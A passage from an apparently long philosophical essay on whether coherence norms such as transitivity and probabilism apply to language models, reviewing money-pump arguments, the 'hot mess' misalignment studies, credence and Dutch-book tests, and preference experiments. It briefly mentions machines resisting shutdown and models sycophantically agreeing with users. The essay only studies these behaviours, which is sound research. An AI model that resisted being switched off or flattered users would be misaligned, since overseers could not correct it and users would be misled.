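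This seems right as a claim about what is likely, but the creature with the balls could avoid losses in more than one way. If it buys a red ball for fifteen blue ones and then sells it for ten, it has lost five blue balls. A fixed price of twelve would prevent this. So would a rule like Thornley's, under which the creature remembers that it paid fifteen and refuses to sell for less. Pressure to avoid losses therefore doesn't always push the creature towards complete preferences. Which remedy it adopts might depend on whether it is easier to settle on a price or to keep a record of its trades.

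### Are more intelligent things more coherent?

If there were a strong pressure towards coherence, we might expect more intelligent things to be more coherent. The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) suspected the opposite and ran a small survey of expert opinion. The fourteen participants, one of whom took part in two roles, all had or were working towards a doctorate and had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both.

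Four participants drew up lists of animals and other organisms, well-known humans, human institutions and machine learning models, 60 entries in all. Five participants ranked the entries by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Sohl-Dickstein didn't tell them his hypothesis. He asked those ranking coherence to consider how well one could explain a thing's behaviour as the pursuit of a single fixed utility function, how well the behaviour fitted a consistent set of goals, and how far the thing was from being "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior".

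Within each of three categories (living creatures, organizations and machine learning models), the things that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. Participants also judged the models to be far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence.

The participants largely agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, so they may have interpreted the question about coherence differently. Sohl-Dickstein calls the survey a pilot experiment and suggests other explanations for its results. Crows may be as coherent as sea anemones, for example, but seem less so because we understand fewer of their actions. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* calls the survey neat but too weak to support conclusions about AI.

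The question he asked is also quite different from whether an agent meets a coherence norm. A woman who wants to raise children, play the cello and run a bakery may have a consistent ranking of every way to spend her day, but an observer would still find it hard to describe her life as the pursuit of one goal. An anemone seems single-minded because it does very little, and if it is arational like the sunflower, it has no attitudes that could cohere.

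Even if intelligence makes things less coherent, it needn't make them less effective. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that a thing's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. A machine with a capability of 10 that applies 80% of it coherently would have an effective capability of 8. A machine with a capability of 100 that applies only 30% of it coherently would have an effective capability of 30, so it could achieve far more despite being less coherent.

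### Measuring the mess

Sohl-Dickstein later helped to test the idea on language models. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, wanted to know whether AI systems fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing something different each time. They had models attempt the same task at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts. Bias is how far the model's average response is from the correct one. Variance is how much its responses vary around their own average. They then defined

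$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}}$$

A score of 0 means the model makes the same mistakes every time, and a score of 1 means its mistakes follow no pattern. For a test that a system passes with probability $p$, the squared bias is $(1-p)^2$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$. For example, three robots might attempt the same two deliveries many times.

| Robot | Success at first delivery | Success at second delivery | Failures overall | Error-incoherence |
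|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes wrong at the second delivery | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0 |
| Goes wrong half the time at each | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.5 |
| Seldom goes wrong at either | 90% | 90% | 10% | 0.9 |

The third robot is the best of the three and has the highest error-incoherence. Error-incoherence depends on the kind of mistakes a system makes, not how many it makes, so a high score doesn't mean the system is generally erratic.

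Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all current in the summer of 2025, on science questions, general knowledge, programming tasks and safety questions. The longer the models spent reasoning or acting, the higher their error-incoherence was. Because difficult questions take longer, the researchers also compared attempts at the same question or programming task. Attempts longer than the median for that task showed much higher error-incoherence than shorter ones, although the two groups were about equally successful.

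The effect of model size was less clear. Among the Qwen3 models, which had up to 32 billion parameters, the larger ones had lower error-incoherence on easy questions and higher error-incoherence on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models got bigger, their bias shrank much faster than their variance. The researchers interpret this as learning the right objective sooner than learning to pursue it reliably. When they averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to the same question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged.

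In a summary of the research, Hägele and colleagues call the effect of longer reasoning their most robust finding and describe the relation with intelligence as inconsistent. They think future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the determined pursuit of an unintended goal.

*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* argues that the results don't support this forecast. It points out that in the Gemma 3 family, larger models had lower error-incoherence on four of five groups of questions. It also objects that, by this measure, a rock would count as extremely coherent and a machine that almost never erred could count as very incoherent. One of the researchers replied that calling the phenomenon "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise term.

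This concession matters for coherence norms because the experiments compare separate attempts, each of which starts afresh. A model that answers "yes" on Monday's run and "no" on Tuesday's hasn't believed a contradiction, just as a jay that chooses differently in two tests needn't have circular preferences. Petersen's mule could likewise go to the hay one day and the water the next without making a mistake either time. A model could also score 0 while giving the same two contradictory answers on every run. The finding about longer reasoning is useful to anyone who relies on these systems, but it provides little evidence about whether their attitudes fit together at any one time.

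### Losing money and being at fault

Money pumps can help an engineer predict what a capable machine will do. If the machine often loses money in a way that it or its makers can detect, and the problem is easy to fix, somebody will probably fix it. So we have some reason to expect the planning robot to stop having circular preferences about charging slots if it trades slots every day. We have less reason to expect consistency among preferences it never acts on.

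A designer has more freedom than the original argument suggests. If Thornley and Petersen are right, she can give a machine incomplete preferences without making it easy to exploit, and she might do so so that it won't resist being switched off. She would have to give it a rule for dealing with series of choices, and then check that further training didn't make its preferences complete. She could also give it complete preferences, which may be simpler. Both machines can avoid losses from money pumps, so she would have to choose between the designs on other grounds.

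These losses may not explain why a machine *ought* to be coherent. Suppose two robots have the same circular preferences about charging slots. One works in a city full of traders, and the other alone in a warehouse where nobody will ever offer it a swap. Only the first will lose money. But if circular preferences are a fault, both robots have it, just as Ravi's beliefs about taxes conflict whether or not he ever fills in a tax return. And if someone paid the first robot $10 each time it went round the circle, it would profit from its preferences, but they would be no more coherent than before.

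One could reply that the warehouse robot is at fault because it could lose money this way, even if nobody ever exploits it. But then we need to know what is bad about the way it would behave in other circumstances. The obvious answer is that it would end up worse off by its own standards, yet each of the three swaps was an improvement by those standards. Grace notes that an agent could infer that losing the money was good, since the loss is equivalent to a series of good exchanges. To reject that inference, we have to say that the robot's preferences about the swaps can't all be right if it also prefers keeping its $3. But then its preferences conflicted before the trader arrived, and the loss only revealed the conflict.

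Rabinowicz, who found the money pump that works even on agents with foresight, also questioned whether an exploitable agent must be irrational. Losing money can give an agent a reason to become coherent. But a robot that removed circular preferences only because they were expensive would be like Feelgood, who avoids contradictions only because they irritate her. If its preferences stopped losing it money, it would no longer try to keep them coherent. On Fink's account, such a robot would not yet be subject to the norm of coherence.

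## Do coherence norms apply to language models?

The engineers who build a planning robot can say which of its records they meant as goals and which as information, but nobody writes such records into a language model. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the program produces the right sort of text, and researchers have to work out whether anything inside it counts as a belief or a preference. If nothing does, the model is arational, and its conflicting answers break no norm. Hofweber and colleagues argue that some language models are arational and others are not, depending on how developers trained them.

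### From predicting text to believing

Hofweber and colleagues start from the difference between belief and other states that represent the world. If you imagine that you are the head chef at a French restaurant, nothing is wrong with your imagining just because you aren't. But if you believe it, the belief is defective simply because it is false, even if it makes you more confident in the kitchen. Truth is the standard of correctness for belief. They grant that a language model's internal states may represent the world, but deny that such a state is a belief unless truth is its standard too.

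In pre-training, the first stage, developers train a model to predict the next token (roughly, the next word) in a vast collection of text. The function of the model's internal states at this stage is to improve those predictions. The model may form a picture of the world because this helps. But if a false, simple picture gave better predictions than a true, complicated one, it would serve that function better. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that a model with only this training has no beliefs. They add that the training text is full of contradictions, which a model that learned it well would reproduce. People should avoid contradictions because they are trying to represent the world, which contains none.

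Most models that people talk to have had further training, in which human raters score answers and developers make the highly rated kinds more likely. Hofweber and colleagues argue that if the raters reward truthful answers, the states behind those answers can acquire truth as their standard and so become beliefs. A model could also acquire this standard if its states responded to what a camera showed, or if developers pre-trained it on text chosen because it was true. Once truth is the standard, a norm of consistency follows, since contradictory beliefs can't all be true.

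One could object that what a state does matters more than what it was rewarded for. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, defends the functionalist view that a state is a belief because of its causal role. She thinks that critics of machine thought confuse the training objective with the mechanism a model uses to achieve it. On this view, if a model can best predict text by building a picture of the world that works as our beliefs do, then it has beliefs, whatever its training rewarded.

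This objection is hard to dismiss because natural selection favored our ancestors for leaving offspring, not for believing truths. If selection or training for something other than truth prevents a state from being a belief, we may not have beliefs either. Hofweber and colleagues could reply that our ancestors' beliefs usually helped them by being true. But a pre-trained model's representation of France presumably also helps it predict text about France by being true. So the line between models with and without further training may be less sharp than they suggest.

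The raters cause a different problem, because they can reward only what seems true to them. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge this worry and leave it for further work. It especially threatens the norm of consistency. Different raters judge different answers, and their opinions may be no more consistent with one another than the text on the internet is. A model that matched all of their opinions perfectly would then contradict itself.

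The best reply is probably that developers want true answers and use raters to get them, much as parents who want their children to know the truth can teach them only what they believe themselves. Developers also train models on mathematical and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. But this reply makes the norm depend on what the developers wanted. Suppose two companies trained identical models with identical ratings, one hoping for true answers and the other for popular ones. It would be odd if only the first model had beliefs and could be incoherent.

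### A number for strength of belief

It isn't obvious what a language model's credences would be, because the model assigns probabilities to tokens and not to whole claims. Hofweber and colleagues connect the two by asking the model "Is it the case that p?" and looking at the probability that it will answer "yes".

This first attempt needs two corrections. The model might agree in other words, such as "yeah" or "indeed", so they add up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting and call the total $as(p)$. It might also avoid the question, for instance by replying that a language model can't discuss such matters. They therefore add up the ways of dissenting as well, call that total $ds(p)$, and ignore every other reply:

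$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

Suppose that when we ask a model about $p$, the probability of assent is 0.60, of dissent 0.20, and of an evasive reply 0.20. If we leave out the evasive replies, its credence in $p$ is 0.60/0.80, or 0.75. When we ask about not-$p$, the probabilities of assent and dissent are 0.28 and 0.42, so its credence in not-$p$ is 0.28/0.70, or 0.40. The two credences add up to 1.15, but probabilism requires them to add up to 1.

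Hofweber and colleagues allow this deliberately. They treat any exact match between the probability of assent to not-$p$ and the probability of dissent from $p$ as a matter of rationality, not as part of having credences. They also leave replies such as "I'm quite sure that $p$" out of the definition, so that researchers can check whether the confidence a model expresses matches its credence.

### The accuracy argument

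To explain why these two credences should add up to 1, Hofweber and colleagues borrow an argument that the philosopher James Joyce published in 1998. If the aim is truth, a credence should be as close as possible to 1 when the claim is true and to 0 when it is false. We can measure how far a set of credences falls short by squaring each distance and adding the squares. The next step is to remove half of the 0.15 excess from each credence.

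| | Credences of 0.75 and 0.40 | Credences of 0.675 and 0.325 |
|---|---|---|
| Error if $p$ is true | 0.25² + 0.40² = 0.2225 | 0.325² + 0.325² = 0.21125 |
| Error if $p$ is false | 0.75² + 0.60² = 0.9225 | 0.675² + 0.675² = 0.91125 |

The second pair is more accurate whether $p$ is true or false, so we can tell that the first pair is needlessly inaccurate without knowing which. Joyce proved that incoherent credences always have a coherent rival that is more accurate in every case, while coherent credences have no such rival if we measure inaccuracy by squared error. Unlike a money pump argument, this one doesn't need a trader, so it would apply equally to a machine that nobody ever tried to exploit.

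The argument depends on squaring the distances. If we add them up unsquared, both pairs have an error of 0.65 if $p$ is true and 1.35 if it is false, and no coherent pair does better in both cases. Defenders of the argument reply that unsquared distance is a bad measure because it rewards exaggeration. Someone who is 75% confident of $p$ would expect an average error of 0.375 from a credence of 0.75, but only 0.25 from a credence of 1.

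The argument also assumes that the aim is accuracy about $p$. Suppose that in a model's training text, 75% of the clear answers to the question about $p$ were "yes", and so were 40% of the clear answers to the question about not-$p$, perhaps because different people answered the two questions. Then 0.75 and 0.40 are exactly right as predictions of text. Moving to 0.675 and 0.325 would make the model more accurate about $p$ by the table's measure, but less accurate about what people write. This supports Hofweber and colleagues' claim that the norm doesn't apply to a model that only predicts text.

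Such a model does obey the axioms of probability when they are applied to text. Its probabilities for all the possible next tokens add up to 1, and multiplying them along a passage gives a probability for the whole passage. In the worked example, the probabilities of assent, dissent and evasion add up to 1 for each question. But applied this way, the axioms don't require the answers to one question to be consistent with the answers to another.

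One might say that the model has beliefs about text and that these should be judged by their truth, since the next word either is "Paris" or isn't. Some philosophers would deny that probabilism applies to those beliefs, because the model could never violate it. Either way, being perfectly coherent about word sequences doesn't make a model coherent about the city of Paris.

### Do the answers reveal beliefs?

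Hofweber and colleagues say that their measure captures only "revealed belief", and that it won't work for models that have learned to lie. But it could also be wrong about an honest model. Suppose training gives a reward of 1 for a true answer and 0 for a false one, and the evidence makes $p$ 75% likely. A model that always answered "yes" would get an average reward of 0.75, while one that answered "yes" three-quarters of the time would get only 0.75² + 0.25², or 0.625. Training would therefore push the probability of "yes" towards 1, and the measure would show near certainty. So the training that is supposed to give a model beliefs can make its yes-or-no answers a worse guide to how strong those beliefs are.

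Hofweber and colleagues also say that a strong belief is harder to give up, but a single credence can't always show how strong a belief is in this sense. If Asha began by assuming that every long-run proportion of heads was equally likely, her credence in heads on the next toss would be 0.5 after one head and one tail, and also after 50 of each. If six of the next eight tosses land heads, her credence rises to 0.67 in the first case but only to 0.52 in the second. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) reports experiments designed to separate the content of a model's belief from the weight of evidence behind it. The model is shown a coin's record, asked for the next outcome, and given 8, 16 or 32 further tosses.

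Many recent tests ask a model to state a probability instead of measuring how likely it is to say "yes". This avoids the problem about rewards but measures something else. Hofweber and colleagues point out that being 90% confident that it will rain is not the same as believing that the chance of rain is 90%, and a stated number could express either. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that if a model's reported confidences can't all come from one set of probabilities, either its underlying beliefs violate the probability axioms or the measurement doesn't capture them accurately.

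### How coherent are the probabilities?

A language model may be incoherent because it violates the norms of belief or because it has accurately learned the patterns in incoherent text. In 2024, Peter Hase, Hofweber and their colleagues tried to separate these possibilities by training a model from scratch on partly artificial text whose coherence they controlled. According to Hofweber and colleagues, the model's probabilities tracked how incoherent the text was, which they take as a sign that rational norms are having an effect. But a good text predictor with no beliefs would presumably show the same pattern.

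*Beyond Calibration* (2026) comes close to testing the credence measure itself. It compares the probabilities that a model gives to a claim and to its negation, as read from the first token of each answer. For Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized model, the sum of the two was often far from 1. The average gap ranged from 0.105 to 0.477, depending on the kind of claim, and didn't shrink when the model was more confident. For a second system, Jev, which produces decisions in a fixed format, the gap fell from 0.142 for its least confident answers to 0.018 for its most confident.

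Models do better on some familiar tests of stated probabilities. Two events can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all, but people often break this rule. *OptimismBench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never broke it in English, while Mistral Large did so in 10% of cases. A second test checked whether the models' probabilities rose steadily with the "dose" of a cause, and for all four models they went the wrong way in about 28% to 33% of cases. This is less clearly a failure of coherence, because whether more of a cause makes its effect more likely usually depends on the facts.

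A more thorough method is to look for a set of bets that would lose a model money whatever happened. Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that such a set, known as a Dutch book, exists exactly when the bettor's probabilities are incoherent. In *Revealed Rationality* (2026), Isaiah Andrews proposed using this theorem to test language models, since the test doesn't require anyone to know the right answers. For *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026), Andrews and Sarkar then asked fifteen models how likely a share price was to rise or fall by various amounts the next day.

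In one particularly incoherent case, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 to a small fall in a share's price, 0.3833 to a small rise, and 0.8167 to one or the other. If each probability were the price in dollars of a ticket that pays $1 when the event happens, you could buy the first two tickets for a total of 78.33 cents and sell the third for 81.67 cents. Whatever the share did, the payouts would cancel out, and you would keep about 3.3 cents.

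The guaranteed profit per dollar staked varied about a hundredfold between models, from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. For GPT-OSS-120B, 95% of answers were identical across five repetitions, so random variation wasn't the main cause of its incoherence. Irrelevant remarks, including a comment from the user about having had coffee that morning, made it less coherent. But when Andrews and Sarkar asked it about all fourteen events in one query, the incoherence almost disappeared, leaving about as much as rounding would produce.

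Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested a harder kind of coherence on newer models. In one of his examples, sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and a model must judge from their records whether a newspaper is careful or careless. On the evidence, there is a 0.258 chance that the newspaper is careful. The chance of closure is 0.114 if it is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The overall chance of closure must therefore be

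$$0.258 \times 0.114 + 0.742 \times 0.374 = 0.307$$

Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate conversation and compared the model's direct answer about the closure with the answer implied by its other estimates. He measured the gap in log-odds, where a difference of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near 50%. He also worded some questions three ways to see whether the gap persisted or only reflected unstable answers.

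| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap detected? | Average reasoning per answer, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | Yes, but small | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | No | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | Yes | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | No | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | Yes | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | No | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | Yes | 1,100 |

The two most coherent models were less than 2 percentage points from coherence on average. Gemini and GLM had the same average gap, but GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers would reduce them, whereas part of Gemini's gap persisted across wordings. Longer reasoning didn't improve coherence. The two most coherent models reasoned least, and models were no more coherent on the wordings of a question that led them to reason for longer.

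In every model, larger gaps also went with larger errors about the true probability, partly because two different answers about the same probability can't both be right. Engineers can therefore use incoherence as a warning of error, even if the models have no beliefs.

A model looks less coherent under a stricter test. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) required estimates to meet four conditions exactly, and no model's estimates did so in more than 0.206% of cases in any subject. A person whose credences were each off by 0.01 would probably do no better.

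### Evidence and updating

Hofweber and colleagues hold that conditionalization and other norms of updating do not apply to current models. In their view, evidence comes from perceiving the world or learning from others, and a language model by itself does neither. Developers can change a model's beliefs by training it further or editing it directly, but these changes are not the model's responses to evidence. Norms on beliefs at a single time still apply to whatever beliefs the model ends up with.

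This exemption is hard to extend to systems that search the web and read what they find. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a system that issues queries, gathers evidence, and revises a written summary and a probability. If a historian gets evidence by reading in an archive, it is hard to see why this system doesn't also get evidence by reading, provided that it has beliefs at all.

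But the whole system may be updating, rather than the language model inside it. The model's weights stay fixed during a search. Only the text it is given changes, and without its notes it would be back where it started. People with severe amnesia who rely on a diary are in a similar position, and we might well say that they have changed their minds as long as the diary is at hand. The system can also leave some of the updating to a formula. In one version, the language model rates how typical the evidence would be if the forecast event were going to happen and if it weren't, and the formula calculates the new probability. Even then, if two pieces of evidence depend on each other, treating them as independent counts the same evidence twice.

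Researchers have also tested how models respond to evidence within a single conversation. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that larger and more capable pre-trained models updated more consistently with Bayes' theorem, the rule used to calculate the new credences that conditionalization requires. This shows that a model can become more coherent without any training for truthfulness. Hofweber and colleagues call pre-trained models like these arational, and the result doesn't refute them, because a system can comply with a norm that doesn't apply to it, as a calculator does.

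*BASIL* (2025) uses Bayes' rule to study sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users. It defines a model's beliefs as the probabilities that researchers elicit from it, so its test doesn't depend on whether those probabilities are beliefs in a fuller sense.

A model that changes its answer when a user objects may look spineless, but the objection could be evidence. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.75 in its answer, and users object to 90% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones. After an objection, its credence should be

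$$\frac{0.75 \times 0.3}{0.75 \times 0.3 + 0.25 \times 0.9} = 0.5$$

A model that then said it was no longer sure would have updated perfectly. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) makes the general point that a changed answer alone shows neither that a model is irrational nor that it has no beliefs. To show that it had updated badly, we would need to know what else it believed, what it took the objection to be evidence of, and whether its answers expressed its beliefs.

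### Preferences in a forced choice

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence on preferences. The researchers drew up 500 possible outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to a 10% fall in global poverty, and repeatedly asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. They found that a utility function predicted the choices of larger models better, and that the largest had circular preferences in under 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes. Random preferences would be circular in about a quarter of such sets.

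Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility. When Mazeika and colleagues let the models answer freely, for example by naming a painting to save from a museum fire, the largest chose the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. The rankings of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini changed little when the researchers translated the questions or altered the punctuation. But coherence didn't guarantee good values, since GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

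Other researchers have found such answers less stable. According to *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell showed in 2025 that scores meant to capture a model's cultural values varied greatly with the format and phrasing of the questions. Mazeika and colleagues also found some instability when they asked GPT-4o to choose between a car and different sums of money. It always took the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000, but at $3,000 it picked whichever option was labelled "A". They interpret the choice of "A" as a way of expressing indifference when a question forces a choice.

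This shows that the model was sensitive to large differences in value, but not that it was indifferent between the car and $3,000. Adding a small bonus would test for indifference, as with the two job offers in the opening section. If GPT-4o was indifferent, it should have taken $3,050 over the car. If it still picked "A" in both orders, it may have had a gap in its preferences. Mazeika and colleagues treat the decisiveness of larger models as a sign of completeness, but researchers can't use forced choices to distinguish indifference from a gap unless they also try small changes.

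In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) question whether a model's preferences follow a single ranking. They tested seven openly available models on jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes, using a strict version of transitivity like the one all twelve jays failed. In nearly every case, the choices violated it more than random variation around a single ranking could explain. For example, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, and the executive before an old woman, but the old woman before the athlete.

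A mixture of several consistent rankings often explained the choices better than a single ranking did. Gemma 4 31B's choices required only one ranking for the moral dilemmas but about three for the jokes, while DeepSeek-R1 14B's required nearly five for the dilemmas. These results don't directly contradict Mazeika and colleagues. A model can have few circular preferences and still fail the stricter test, and a single ranking can predict most choices while missing a pattern in the rest.

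Chawla and colleagues say only that the models behave *as if* they had several rankings. If several rankings do take turns determining the answers, the model resembles the company board whose directors each had consistent preferences but whose majority votes were circular. We might then doubt that any one agent has circular preferences. This reply works less well when the model ranks cities by population. Two different population rankings can't both be correct, so if both express the model's beliefs, those beliefs conflict.

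Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, accept that models have consistent rankings but ask whether those rankings affect how well the models do other tasks. They first repeated the forced-choice method with seven models and found utilities that correctly predicted 94% of further choices. They then had each model write essays, grant summaries, incident reports and translations for a competition. If the entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the entry written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance.

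The models could have done better work, since the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time when Zhou and Ackerman added a plea for effort. When the sponsor was going to fund something plainly harmful, the judges preferred the entry to one with no sponsor only 40.5% of the time. So the text about funding could affect the work, but the models' own rankings didn't. If a person said she would much rather save one group of animals than another, but never tried any harder for the first group, we would wonder whether she had the preference. She might also be a professional who always works equally hard, but the effect of the plea counts against this explanation for the models.

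Some tests concern a model's judgements about what somebody else wants. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models how much a person would pay for various things. If she would pay $30 for a lamp and $20 for a book, she should be willing to pay $10 to exchange the book for the lamp. The models' answers were not consistent in this way, so no single utility function could reproduce them. If this shows incoherence in the models' attitudes, the incoherence is in their beliefs about the person, and their own preferences may be unaffected.

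### Irrational, or without attitudes?

We can explain an incoherent answer by saying that the model has irrational beliefs, that it has no beliefs, or that our way of asking distorted them. The size of the failure can help us choose. On Davidson's view, and on Cherniak's more modest one, a system whose states hardly ever fit together would have no beliefs. The best models in Potash's test were off by less than 2 percentage points, so their incoherence is no reason to deny that they have beliefs. Qwen's first-token probabilities are a more serious case, but the first token of an answer may be a poor measure of what the model believes.

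Passing the tests doesn't establish that a model has beliefs either. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* reports that Herrmann and Levinstein proposed accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use as connected standards for attributing beliefs to models. To count as a belief, a state should fit with the model's other states and guide what the model does. Zhou and Ackerman's models had highly coherent rankings, but these failed a test of whether they guided what the models did. The case that these models have preferences is therefore weaker than the coherence of their rankings suggests. If they have no preferences, the norm of transitivity doesn't apply to them, however well their rankings satisfy it.

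A language model can also take on different roles, answering as a weather forecaster in one conversation and as a character in a novel in another. *Revealed Rationality* suggests testing coherence within one role, because it isn't clear that the probabilities a model gives in different roles should agree. An actor doesn't contradict himself by playing a believer on Monday and an atheist on Tuesday. But an actor also has his own beliefs, and we may not know which of a model's roles, if any, expresses the model's own beliefs.

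Even within one role, most of these experiments put each question in a separate conversation. The "hot mess" experiments also compared attempts that each started afresh. On Worsnip's account, people can hold incoherent attitudes as long as they don't see them clearly together, and GPT-OSS-120B fits this description well. It gave incoherent probabilities when asked each question alone, but almost perfectly coherent ones when asked all fourteen at once.

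However, the model may only have learned that numbers in such a list should add up. It would then be like Fink's character Feelgood, who avoids contradictions for the wrong reason. In a stronger test, researchers would show the model two of its own earlier answers that conflict, without asking it to be consistent, and see which one it revised. If it usually gave up the answer with less evidence, and then changed its other answers and its plans to match, a rule about lists would be a poor explanation. If it repeated both answers even though the conflict was obvious, Worsnip would say that at least one of them had never expressed a belief.

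A model could pass this test for beliefs and fail a similar one for preferences. Fink allows that a person may fall under one norm and not another, as Jack and Jill do, and so could a language model. The existing evidence better supports holding the strongest models to consistency and probabilism than to transitivity, because their choices between outcomes have so far shown little connection with how hard they work to bring them about.
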